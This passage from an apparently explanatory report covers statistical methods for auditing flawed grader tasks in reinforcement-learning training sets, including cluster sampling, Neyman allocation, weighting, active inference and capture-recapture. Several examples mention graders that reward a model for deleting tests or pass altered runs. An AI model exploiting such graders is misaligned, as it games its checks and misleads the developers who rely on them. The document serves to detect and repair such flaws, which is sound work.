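The last factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is what the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the *design effect*, which measures how much reviewing related tasks inflates the variance. For ten reviews in each of ten families with a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 100 reviews therefore give as much information about the flaw rate as about 27 independent reviews (100 / 3.7). If 8 of the 100 find a flaw, the 95 percent interval is about 2 to 24 percent, instead of the 4 to 15 percent it would be if the reviews were independent.

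The loss depends on both the correlation and the number of reviews per family. For 100 reviews, the equivalent number of independent reviews is:

| How the 100 reviews are spread | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of 100 families | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 in each of 50 families | 91 | 77 | 53 |
| 5 in each of 20 families | 71 | 45 | 22 |
| 10 in each of 10 families | 53 | 27 | 11 |

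Correlations of this size occur in model evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the standard errors of models' scores with and without an allowance for related questions. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages, the allowance made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, it made the standard error 3.05 times as large. These figures are based on models' scores, so they don't measure how often related tasks share flaws.

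Flaws could be more strongly correlated when tasks share grader code. Abrich planted the same error in several variants of a template, and in 107 of 109 such groups the grader gave every variant the same verdict. Much of this agreement is uninformative because the graders rejected most planted errors anyway. The five AppWorld templates where repetition stored an extra record are better evidence. In each one, the grader either passed all three variants or rejected all three. Similarly, the 36 altered runs that WorkArena's form grader passed are much weaker evidence than 36 independent results, because they cover only 12 fields, three runs each, in two form templates.

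A developer that reviews only ten families can't estimate the correlation reliably from its own results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes how standard intervals fail for small sets of clustered questions and considers a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate.

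The correlation that weakens the estimate also makes relatives of flawed tasks worth reviewing. If the overall flaw rate is *p*, the chance that a relative of a flawed task is also flawed is

*p* + ρ(1 − *p*) = 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.92 ≈ 36 percent

This is more than four times the rate for a random task. To check whether its families help predict flaws, the developer could review one other task from the same family as each of the 8 flawed tasks. If the correlation is 0.3, about three of those relatives should be flawed. If belonging to the same family made no difference, the chance of finding three or more would be only 2 percent.

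Spreading reviews over many families is better for finding new kinds of flaw. Suppose the 5,000 tasks form 500 families of ten, and every task in five of those families has a grader that rewards deleting tests. Reviewing one task in each of 100 families has a 67 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five, compared with 10 percent for reviewing all ten tasks in each of ten families. *VisualAgentBench* applied this broad approach to WebArena, choosing 165 tasks from different templates and correcting 39 of them, including wrong answers and matching rules that were too strict. Taking one task per family gives tasks in small families a higher chance of selection, so an estimate for the whole training set needs weights.

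Concentrating review on one family is useful once the developer knows that the family is flawed and wants to find every affected task or check a repair. This can take many reviews. If 30 random reviews in a large family find nothing after a repair, up to 10 percent of its tasks could still be flawed, by the rule of three. When a program can run the original counterexample on every task in the family, people need to review only the tasks where the result is unclear.

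### Adding a flawed task's relatives to the sample

In *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, Thompson (1989) developed a way to combine a random sample with a search for related cases. It suits surveys of rare animals or mineral deposits, where one find makes another nearby more likely. The surveyor draws a random sample of units, such as squares on a map. Whenever a square contains what the surveyor is looking for, the surveyor adds its neighbours to the sample, then the neighbours of any new finds, until there are no more to add. A training task's neighbours can be the other tasks in its family.

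The plain average of such a sample is biased. Suppose 400 of the developer's 5,000 tasks are flawed, and they make up 40 families of ten. The developer reviews 100 tasks at random and finds 8 flawed ones, which belong to 7 of these families. It then reviews the other 62 tasks in those 7 families, which brings the total to 70 flawed tasks in 162 reviews, or 43 percent, although the true rate is 8 percent. The average is too high because a flawed task enters the sample if the developer draws any of the ten members of its family, while a sound task enters only if the developer draws that task itself.

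The simplest remedy is to calculate the flaw rate from the first 100 reviews alone. As PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide from a US national laboratory, explains, the usual average of the initial random sample is unbiased. Thompson also derived estimates that use the later finds. One of them divides the number of flawed tasks found in a family by the chance that the initial sample would reach any of them. With *N* tasks in total, *n* in the initial sample and *m* flawed tasks in the family, that chance is

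1 − (*N* − *m* choose *n*) / (*N* choose *n*)

where "choose" gives the number of possible samples of size *n*. For a family of ten flawed tasks it is 18.3 percent, so each such family counts as 10 / 0.183, or about 55 flawed tasks. Seven families give an estimate of about 382 flawed tasks, or 7.6 percent.

The extra reviews don't necessarily make the estimate more precise. Thompson compared the method with simple random samples of the same expected size on maps of 400 squares. When the survey counted objects in a few tight clusters, the adaptive method was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient. When it recorded only whether each square contained anything, which is like recording whether a task is flawed, its estimate was no more precise than one from a simple random sample until the initial sample reached about 50 squares, or one in eight. With 10 initial squares, its variance was 1.7 times that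 of the simple random sample. The developer's initial sample covers only one task in 50, so it should add relatives to find flaws, not to improve the estimate.

Reviewing every relative of a flawed task can also exhaust the budget. A single flawed task in a family of 400 would use all 300 remaining reviews. *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018) mentions this lack of control over sample size and the difficulty of defining neighbours. It describes a 2005 design by Salehi and Smith that needs no neighbours and keeps the final sample size within reasonable bounds. The developer could also review at most five relatives in each family where it finds a flaw. It would then lack the count of flawed tasks in each family that Thompson's estimate requires, but it could still estimate the flaw rate from the first 100 reviews.

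### Copying an expert's label to similar tasks

*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes software that groups suspected flaws by meaning and picks which ones an expert should see. When the expert confirms a flaw, the software copies that label to similar cases, a technique called *label propagation*. The paper proposes this method for auditing learned reward models and reports no experiment, so the method's accuracy on training tasks is unknown. BugStone, which uses a related idea, has been tested, but people still had to check its matches, and 38 percent of those they checked were wrong.

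The earlier example suggests that copied labels would often be wrong. With a flaw rate of 8 percent and a correlation of 0.3, 64 percent of the relatives of a flawed task are sound. Copying the label "sound" is also risky, because a relative of a sound task still has a 5.6 percent chance of being flawed. That is only slightly below the average of 8 percent, so the developer would be clearing tasks on very little evidence.

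A copied label can still help decide which task to review next. The log should record it separately from completed reviews, so that it isn't counted in the flaw rate. The developer can measure how often copied labels are right by giving reviewers a random sample of the tasks that received them, with the labels hidden.

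## Splitting the budget between finding flaws and measuring them

The developer has 300 reviews left to divide between finding flaws and measuring how common they are. A reviewer looking for flaws should start with a task that is 95 percent likely to have one, but reviewing that task adds almost nothing to the measurement because the developer can already guess the result. For measurement, the most informative task is one with an even chance of a flaw.

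### A priority score for finding flaws

For finding flaws, the developer can rank tasks by what a review is expected to achieve per hour:

priority = chance of a flaw × harm if trained on × chance of repair / review hours

Suppose Task A may have a false fail that wastes some compute, and Task B may reward a model for deleting tests. Harm has no natural unit, so the developer sets it at 1 for Task A and guesses 10 for Task B:

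| | Chance of a flaw | Harm | Chance of repair | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 40% | 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.36 |
| Task B | 5% | 10 | 80% | 2 | 0.20 |

Task A comes first. If the harm from Task B is 20 rather than 10, Task B's priority is 0.40 and the order reverses. No published experiment shows which value is closer.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four inputs is typically off by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the score is typically off by a factor of 2^√4, or 4. The tasks at the top of the list will tend to have scores that are too high. The developer can check the first input, the chance that a task is flawed, against its reviews, since about 40 percent of the tasks given a 40 percent chance should turn out to be flawed. It has no similar check for harm, so sorting harm into two or three broad classes is more honest than assigning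 a precise number. If many tasks use the same grader code, the developer should add their harm together, because one repair fixes them all.

The score should include the chance of repair because the most likely errors aren't always the ones most worth pursuing. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared two ways of ranking language models' answers to mathematics problems: the model's own verdict on its answer, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When people could review 5 percent of the answers, the probe caught more of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. A second experiment replaced review with extra computation for the 10 percent of problems ranked most doubtful, and the probe beat the model's own verdict only for the weaker of two models. Extra computation fails to correct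 some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so a ranking that is good at finding errors can be mediocre at finding the answers that extra computation will fix. A developer can always drop a flawed task, so the chance of repair matters most for tasks that are too valuable to drop.

### Four ways to spend 300 reviews

Suppose the developer's ranking puts 500 tasks in a high-risk group, where 40 percent are flawed. Of the other 4,500 tasks, 4.4 percent are flawed. Each group contains about 200 flawed tasks, and the overall flaw rate is about 8 percent. The developer doesn't know these flaw rates. It treats each group as a *stratum*, meaning it samples each group separately, at its own sampling rate.

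| Plan | High-risk reviews | Other reviews | Flawed tasks found | Standard error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All high-risk | 300 | 0 | 120 | No estimate |
| 200/100 split | 200 | 100 | 84 | 1.9 points |
| Simple random sample | about 30 | about 270 | 24 | 1.6 points |
| Neyman allocation | 63 | 237 | 36 | 1.4 points |

These figures assume the developer draws tasks at random within each group and reviewers catch every flaw. They omit the small finite-population correction. If flaws cluster in families, the design effect would increase the standard errors.

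The first plan finds the most flawed tasks but gives no information about the other 4,500, which could contain 20 flawed tasks or 2,000. Neyman allocation, explained below, gives the most precise estimate. It also finds more flawed tasks than the simple random sample, which would need about 400 reviews to match its precision. The 200/100 split finds 70 percent as many flawed tasks as the first plan and still produces an estimate.

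Even the first plan leaves most flaws in place. Gulati and Wunder give an identity for the error rate among unreviewed items, which for tasks is

remaining flaw rate = overall rate × (1 − share of flawed tasks found) / (1 − share of tasks reviewed)

Finding 120 of the 400 flawed tasks with 300 reviews leaves a flaw rate of 0.08 × 0.70 / 0.94, or 6.0 percent, compared with 7.7 percent under Neyman allocation. Removing flawed tasks one at a time therefore does little for a training set of this size. A review helps much more when it uncovers a flaw that a program can find in many other tasks, or when it shows that the whole set needs better graders.

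### Deriving Neyman allocation

The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave his name to the split that makes the estimate most precise. Let *W* be a group's share of all tasks, *p* its flaw rate and *n* the number of reviews it gets. The standard deviation of a single result in the group is *S* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). To estimate the overall rate, the developer multiplies each group's observed rate by *W* and adds the products. The variance of this estimate is the sum over groups of

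*W*²*S*² / *n*

Adding one review to a group lowers that group's term by about *W*²*S*²/*n*². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a review from the second group to the first makes the estimate more precise. At the best split no such move helps, so *WS*/*n* must be the same in every group, which makes each group's number of reviews proportional to *WS*.

For the high-risk group, *WS* is 0.1 × 0.490 = 0.049. For the others it is 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.185. The high-risk group gets 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.185), or 21 percent of the 300 reviews, which is 63. The variance is

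0.049² / 63 + 0.185² / 237 ≈ 0.00018

and its square root is about 1.4 percentage points. If reviews in one group take longer, the developer divides that group's *WS* by the square root of the hours per review. A group whose tasks take four times as long gets half as many reviews, relative to the others, as it otherwise would.

The developer can only guess the flaw rates that the formula needs, but bad guesses do little harm here, unlike in the priority score. If the developer guessed that only 1 percent of the other tasks were flawed, it would split the reviews 106 to 194, and the standard error would rise from 1.35 to 1.41 points.

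A guess of zero is the exception, because the formula would then give the group no further reviews. If 4.4 percent of a group's tasks are flawed, a pilot sample of 20 has a 40 percent chance of containing no flaws. Ameur and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a minimum rate of human audits for every group and using a random pilot to set the rest. Their simulations also suggest that adjusting the split helps little. With 20,000 attempts to judge, using a pilot gave a variance 7.6 percent above the best possible, compared with 7.7 percent for auditing all attempts at the same rate. With 500,000 attempts, the pilot method was within 1.8 percent of the best. The developer has more to gain from adjusting the split because its two groups differ more. A simple random sample would have a variance 34 percent above that of Neyman allocation.

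### Weighting results from an unequal sample

Under the 200/100 split, reviewers find about 84 flawed tasks in 300 reviews. A developer who divided 84 by 300 would report a flaw rate of 28 percent, three and a half times the true rate. The same mistake would give 12 percent under Neyman allocation and 40 percent if reviewers checked only high-risk tasks.

The correction is to divide each result by the chance that the task had of being selected. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits this *inverse-probability weighting* to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. With *N* tasks in total, the estimate is

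(1 / *N*) × sum over reviewed tasks of (result / chance of selection)

where the result is 1 for a flawed task and 0 for a sound one. A flawed task with a selection chance of 0.4 adds 1/0.4 = 2.5 to the sum 40 percent of the time and nothing the rest of the time. On average it adds 1, which is what it should. The same holds for any other chance above zero, so the estimate is unbiased.

In the 200/100 split, a high-risk task has a 200 in 500 chance of selection and a weight of 2.5. Any other task has a 100 in 4,500 chance and a weight of 45. If reviewers find 80 flawed tasks in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimate is

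(80 × 2.5 + 4 × 45) / 5,000 = 7.6 percent

With a fifth flawed task in the second group, the estimate would be 8.5 percent. A few heavily weighted results largely determine the estimate. If the developer gave a task only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected for review and it turned out to be flawed, that task alone would add 20 percentage points.

Weights work only if the developer knows each task's chance of selection, so the developer should record those chances in the review log when drawing the sample. A task that someone picked by hand because it looked odd has no known chance, so its result belongs in the list of flaws but not in the estimate. Weights also can't correct an estimate from the first plan, because that plan gives 4,500 tasks no chance of selection.

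However, the developer already has its first 100 random reviews. About 90 of them will have covered tasks outside the high-risk group and found about 4 flawed. Combining these with 300 new high-risk reviews would give an overall standard error of about 2.0 points. But the Wilson interval for 4 flawed tasks in 90 is 1.7 to 10.9 percent, so about 80 to 490 of the 4,500 tasks outside the group could be flawed. With the 200/100 split, the developer would have about 190 reviews of those tasks. If 8 found flaws, the range would be about 100 to 360 flawed tasks.

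Getting the narrower range means finding about 36 fewer flawed tasks. That is worthwhile if the narrower range could change a decision. For example, the developer might postpone training if the other tasks could include 490 flawed ones, but go ahead if they could include at most 360.

The developer can reuse the first 100 reviews this way only if it did not use their results to form the groups. Suppose it moved every flawed task from the first sample, along with its family, into the high-risk group. The first sample would then contain no flawed tasks from outside that group, so the estimate for the other tasks would be zero, however many were flawed.

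### Combining machine verdicts with human reviews

Random human reviews can also correct an AI judge's average verdict across all 5,000 tasks. The developer adds the average difference (human − judge) in the random sample to the judge's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, but they trace its simplest form to the "difference estimator" in survey sampling.

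The machine verdicts cover every task, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the average difference. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*. The method therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the human verdicts do.

Suppose the judge flags exactly the 500 high-risk tasks, so its average verdict is 10 percent. In a typical random sample of 300 tasks, it will flag 18 sound tasks and miss 12 flawed ones. The human verdict minus the judge's is −1 for the 18, +1 for the 12 and 0 for the rest, which averages −2 percent. This gives the correct estimate of 10 − 2 = 8 percent. But the differences have a variance of about 0.10, compared with 0.074 for the human verdicts alone. The standard error therefore rises from 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the developer would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

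*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by multiplying every machine verdict by a number λ, chosen from the data. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ guarantees a variance no higher than that of the human verdicts alone. When the machine has judged every task, the best value is

λ = covariance of human and machine verdicts / variance of machine verdicts

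In the example this is 0.032 / 0.09, or 0.36. A flag then counts as about a third of a flaw, because flagged tasks are 36 percentage points more likely to be flawed than the others. The standard error falls to 1.44 points. This is only slightly better than using human verdicts alone, but it is the largest gain possible with such a mediocre judge and a simple random sample.

A better judge would help much more. If it flagged 300 of the 400 flawed tasks and only 60 sound ones, the standard error would be about 1.0 point even with λ = 1. Without the judge, the developer would need about 690 random reviews to get the same precision.

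### Reviewing where the machine is likely to be wrong

*Active inference*, which Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed, combines machine verdicts with unequal sampling. Each task has its own chance of review, and the estimate is the average over all tasks of

machine verdict + (human − machine) / chance of review

where the second term is zero for tasks that nobody reviews. If every task has the same chance, this is prediction-powered inference. Zrnic and Candès derived that the best chance for each task is proportional to the typical size of the machine's error on it:

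√(expected value of (human − machine)²)

If the machine gives an accurate probability of a flaw, *p*, this equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), the *S* in Neyman allocation. A task with a 40 percent chance of a flaw should then be 2.4 times as likely to get a review as one with a 4.4 percent chance. For someone who only wants to find flaws, reviewing the first task is worth nine times as much as reviewing the second.

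In one test, Zrnic and Candès used survey data to estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election. A model predicted each person's answer from their age, party and other background. Active inference, which chooses whom to ask, needed over 85 percent fewer answers than a plain random sample for the same precision, but only about 25 percent fewer than prediction-powered inference with random sampling. Most of the reduction came from good predictions rather than from choosing whom to ask. The choice mattered more in an analysis of age and income in census data, where active inference needed over 60 percent fewer answers than random sampling.

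Active inference depends on knowing where the machine is likely to be wrong. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only 10 answers, it did worse than random sampling with the same model. Retraining after every 100 new answers fixed this. A developer who has found only 8 flawed tasks is closer to the 10-answer case than to the successful tests.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found a similar problem with language models. They used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label for political bias, politeness or misinformation. The model was often overconfident, which gave some texts a tiny chance of selection and therefore a huge weight if selected. To fix this, they blended the unequal chances with equal ones, moving closer to equal chances when the estimates of the model's errors were poor. In their tests,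 the blend was essentially never worse than either method alone.

A simple option is for the developer to choose tasks for half of its 300 reviews at random, with equal chances. Every task would then have at least a 3 percent chance of review, and no weight could exceed about 33. If the developer also wants separate flaw rates for coding, mathematics and office work, it has to divide the budget both among the three areas and within each. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) describes making these two choices together as an additional challenge. None of these tests used training tasks, and flaws in graders may be harder to predict than survey answers.

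### Tax audits that recover money and measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces the same trade-off. It audits suspicious returns to recover unpaid tax, and separately audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

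Henderson and colleagues used the random-sample audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population, because the IRS had examined every return in them. Each year, a selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, a share similar to the developer's 300 of 5,000 tasks. A model predicted the unpaid tax on each return from 500 pieces of information. Audit results arrived a year late, as they usually do in practice, so the methods chose returns at random for the first two years. The researchers ran every method on 20 different subsets of the data.

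The simplest method audits the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax and uses the model's predictions to estimate the overall average. Another picks 10 percent of its audits at random. A third, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, gives riskier groups a larger share of the audits, and draws at random within each group. Because each return's chance of selection is known, this method can use inverse-probability weights.

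| Selection | Source of estimate | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted | Model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% random, rest highest predicted | Model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% random, rest highest predicted | Random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | Weighted audits | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
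| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for precision | Weighted audits | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | Random audits | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average. Estimates from random audits alone are unbiased in theory, so the 4.3 percent bias in the third row comes from the small number of audits.

Including some random audits cost little money. The confidence intervals for tax recovered overlapped for every method except the fully random one, which recovered less than a third as much as the others. Random audits also bothered more people for little return, since 53 percent found less than $200, compared with 37 to 38 percent for the targeted methods in the table.

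The unbiased estimates were not the most accurate, though. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 25 percent for Adaptive Bin Sampling at its more precise setting:

√(0.6² + 24.5²) ≈ 24.5

For the model's estimate with 10 percent random audits, the same calculation gives about 10 percent. Henderson and colleagues still consider the model's estimate unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. A developer doesn't have to meet a government standard and could report both estimates. But it would need the random reviews to notice if the model's estimate was badly wrong.

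Over the years of the test, the IRS model was also trained on thousands of past audits, including the random ones from the first two years. A developer starting with 100 reviews would probably get a weaker ranking and so gain less from targeting.

### Sampling every document before inspecting the worst

Software inspectors often have too little time to check all their documents. In *sample-driven inspection*, they read a small part of every document, estimate how many faults each one contains, and spend the rest of their time on the worst. Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin's *Sample-Driven Inspections* gives an example with five documents that contain 5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 severe faults. Reading 20 percent of each reveals 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3 faults, so the inspectors read the rest of the third and fifth documents. In total they read 52 percent of the material, which contains 35 of the 55 faults, or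 64 percent. The sample ranked the fourth document too low, but the method still did better than choosing documents at random.

They tested the method in a simulation with ten documents containing 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 faults. The inspectors had enough time to read 55 percent of the material. When they sampled 20 percent of every document first, the material they read in the median run contained 68 percent of the faults. Even a perfect ranking could have covered at most about 73 percent with that budget. When the faults were bunched in parts of each document, which made the samples less representative, the median fell to 63 percent. These percentages count every fault in the material that inspectors read, including those they overlooked.

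The number and skill of the inspectors had little effect on the ranking, as long as each inspector was equally good on all documents. Skill did greatly affect how many faults they found afterwards. Thelin and colleagues recommend having one inspector sample 20 to 30 percent of each document.

There is less evidence from real documents. *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness* (Runeson and Thelin, 2003) applied the method to inspection data from industrial requirements specifications. The method beat random selection in most cases, even though the faults were spread rather evenly. A follow-up, *Applying sampling to improve software inspections* (Thelin, Ahrefors and colleagues, 2004), used industrial data to check the simulation model.

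Task families could take the place of documents, but a few reviews provide much less information about a family than 20 percent of the text provides about a document with dozens of faults. Suppose the 5,000 tasks come from 50 authors, with 100 tasks each. Five authors have a flaw rate of 40 percent and the other 45 have a rate of 4.4 percent. If the developer had used its first 100 reviews on two random tasks from each author, it would have found at least one flaw for about three of the five bad authors and about four of the other 45. It could not tell which of these seven were the bad authors, and it would have found no flaws for the remaining two bad authors.

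A second round of five reviews for each of the seven authors would find another flaw in the tasks of 92 percent of the bad authors and 20 percent of the others. After these 35 reviews, the developer would have about four suspect authors, three of them bad, and 265 reviews to divide between the suspects' tasks and everyone else's.

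## Estimating missed flaws from the overlap between reviewers

The developer planned its 300 remaining reviews on the assumption that reviewers catch every flaw in the tasks they open. Planting flaws is one way to find out how many they miss. Another is to have two people review the same tasks independently and compare their findings. A method called *capture-recapture* uses the overlap between their findings to estimate the total number of flaws, including those neither reviewer found.

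### Two people review the same 150 tasks

Suppose the developer spends all 300 reviews on 150 of its high-risk tasks, with reviewers A and B each examining every one. A finds 42 flaws and B finds 36, including 28 that A also finds. To keep the example simple, no task has more than one flaw.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| A missed it | 8 | ? | ? |
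| Total | 36 | ? | ? |

Together they found 50 different flaws. The question mark in the middle stands for the flaws both missed, not the 100 tasks in which neither found anything, because most of those tasks are probably sound.

Of the flaws that A found, B found 28 and missed 14, a ratio of two to one. If B is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not A found it, the same ratio should hold for the flaws that A missed. B found 8 of those, so B should have missed about 4:

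missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both = 14 × 8 / 28 = 4

Adding the 50 known flaws gives a total of 54. Let *n*A and *n*B be the numbers that A and B found, and *m* the number they both found. The four cells of the table then add up to

*m* + (*n*A − *m*) + (*n*B − *m*) + (*n*A − *m*)(*n*B − *m*) / *m* = *n*A × *n*B / *m*

This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives it from the same kind of table. The overlap also gives each reviewer's detection rate, with no need to plant flaws. B found 28 of A's 42 flaws, or 67 percent, and A found 28 of B's 36, or 78 percent.

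Now suppose A and B again find 42 and 36 flaws, but only 18 are on both lists, which neither reviewer could tell from their own list. Together they have found 60 different flaws, ten more than before, but the estimated total rises to 42 × 36 / 18 = 84, so about 24 are missing.

Both estimates cover only the 150 tasks that A and B read, however closely the reviewers agree. The developer could extend the estimates to the rest of its 500 high-risk tasks only if it had drawn the 150 at random from those 500.

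Double review also finds fewer flaws than assigning the reviewers separate tasks. If A and B had each reviewed a different 150 high-risk tasks, they would have found about 42 + 36 = 78 flaws instead of 50. The difference of 28 is the number of flaws they both found. A plan that takes less reviewer time is to double-review a random 50 of the tasks, which would give an overlap of about nine, and use the resulting detection rates for the rest.

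### Chapman's correction

The Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by the overlap, so it is unreliable when the overlap is small. If A and B happen to share no findings, the estimate is infinite. Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951, which Schwarz (2025), in *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, gives as

estimated total = (*n*A + 1)(*n*B + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

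To see why adding ones helps, treat B's findings as a random draw of *n*B flaws from all *N*, of which A has already marked *n*A. The chance of exactly *m* matches is

(*n*A choose *m*) × (*N* − *n*A choose *n*B − *m*) / (*N* choose *n*B)

Dividing (*n*A choose *m*) by *m* + 1 gives the same result as dividing (*n*A + 1 choose *m* + 1) by *n*A + 1. With that substitution, summing over every possible *m* counts the ways to draw *n*B + 1 items from *N* + 1. The average value of 1/(*m* + 1) is therefore

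(*N* + 1) / ((*n*A + 1)(*n*B + 1))

So (*n*A + 1)(*n*B + 1)/(*m* + 1) averages *N* + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves *N*. The result is exact when *n*A + *n*B is at least *N*, as in a set of 54 flaws. Otherwise the sum leaves out some draws and the estimate is slightly low. According to Schwarz, this bias is under 2 percent if the expected overlap is above 4, which is safe to assume when the observed overlap is more than 7.

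The variance comes from taking the same step twice. The average of

(*n*A + 1)(*n*A + 2)(*n*B + 1)(*n*B + 2) / ((*m* + 1)(*m* + 2))

is (*N* + 1)(*N* + 2), or *N*² + 3*N* + 2. Subtracting three times Chapman's estimate and another 2 leaves an unbiased estimate of *N*². The square of Chapman's estimate minus this quantity then estimates the variance, and it simplifies to

(*n*A + 1)(*n*B + 1)(*n*A − *m*)(*n*B − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))

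For an overlap of 28, Chapman's estimate is 53.9 and its variance is 7.1, which makes the standard error 2.7. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either way would run from 48.7 to 59.1. But the reviewers have already found 50 flaws, so the total can't be as low as 48.7.

Colorado State University's *Huggins Closed Captures Models* describes an interval that avoids this by applying only to the missed flaws. It divides and multiplies their estimated number by

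*C* = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + variance / missed²))

With 3.9 missed flaws, *C* is about 3.4, so the interval runs from roughly 1 to 13 missed flaws.

| Found by both | Different flaws found | Chapman's estimate of the total | Estimated missed | 95 percent interval for missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50 | 53.9 | 3.9 | 1–13 |
| 18 | 60 | 82.7 | 22.7 | 10–51 |

The developer can be fairly confident that the second pair of reviewers missed more flaws than the first pair, but can't be confident about how many either pair missed.

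### From counting fish to counting software defects

The idea is older than both of the people it is named after. In the early 19th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace used birth registers to estimate the population of France, with newborns as the marked individuals. *Introduction to the handbook* (2005), from the US Geological Survey, reports that he had data from communities with 2,037,615 inhabitants and about 71,866 births a year, so newborns made up 3.5 percent of their population. France had about a million births a year, so he estimated its population at about 28 million.

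The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen studied the abundance of fish in enclosed waters in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln estimated the number of ducks from returned leg bands in 1930. Scholars dispute whether Petersen ever used the estimator named after him, and *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?* (Goudie and Goudie, 2007) examines who deserves the credit. Schwarz gives an early example from Knut Dahl, who caught 109 trout in a small Norwegian lake, clipped a fin on each and released them. A second catch of 177 trout included 57 with a clipped fin, so the lake held about 109 × 177 / 57 = 338 trout.

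*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method's first use in software to Mills, who in 1972 planted artificial defects in a program before testing it. The planted defects served as the marked fish, much as seeded flaws do in a test of reviewers' detection rates. Critics objected that planted defects were much easier to find than real ones. In 1973 Basin used two testers instead and treated the defects found by the first as the marked ones.

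Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs brought the method to software inspection, in which people look for defects by reading a design or program without running it. Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) date this to 1992 in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The inspectors searched alone before they met, so each person's list was a separate capture. Briand and colleagues report that Eick's team described 13 such inspections, most of which had found between 20 and 50 defects. The true number of defects was unknown, so the team could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did.

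Reviewing a grader is more like inspecting a design than trapping animals, because a flaw can't disappear or become harder to find between two searches. No published trial seems to have tested the method on reinforcement learning tasks.

### Four assumptions about flaws and reviewers

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate allows reviewer A to be better than reviewer B, but it assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. Software researchers usually choose among four models, which Briand and colleagues take from work on animal populations, including *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations* (Otis, Burnham and colleagues, 1978). In the models' names, *t* stands for the time of a trapping session, which corresponds here to a reviewer, and *h* stands for heterogeneity among the animals, which correspond to flaws.

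| Model | Do flaws differ in difficulty? | Do reviewers differ in skill? | Chance that a reviewer finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No | The same in every case |
| Mt | No | Yes | Depends on the reviewer |
| Mh | Yes | No | Depends on the flaw |
| Mth | Yes | Yes | Reviewer's skill × flaw's ease |

For M0, let every reviewer find every flaw with probability *p*. A and B together should then report 2*Np* findings, and *Np*² flaws should be in both lists. Eliminating *p* gives

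*N* = (*n*A + *n*B)² / (4*m*)

For A and B, M0 gives 78² / 112 = 54.3, almost the same as Lincoln-Petersen's 54, because the two reviewers found similar numbers of flaws. The estimates differ more when the two captures differ more in size. For Dahl's trout, M0 gives 359 fish instead of 338.

Mth is the most realistic of the four models for graders. Under this model, a reviewer with a skill of 0.8 has a 72 percent chance of finding a flaw with an ease of 0.9, such as a test that requires an unmentioned function name. For a flaw with an ease of 0.3, such as a missing check on the number of payment requests, the chance is 24 percent. If flaws differ like this, the overlap consists mostly of easy flaws, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too low.

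Results from two reviewers cannot show whether some flaws are harder to find than others. They consist of three counts (flaws found by A only, by B only and by both), and the model Mt has three unknowns: the total number of flaws and the two detection rates. Mt therefore fits any result perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is right.

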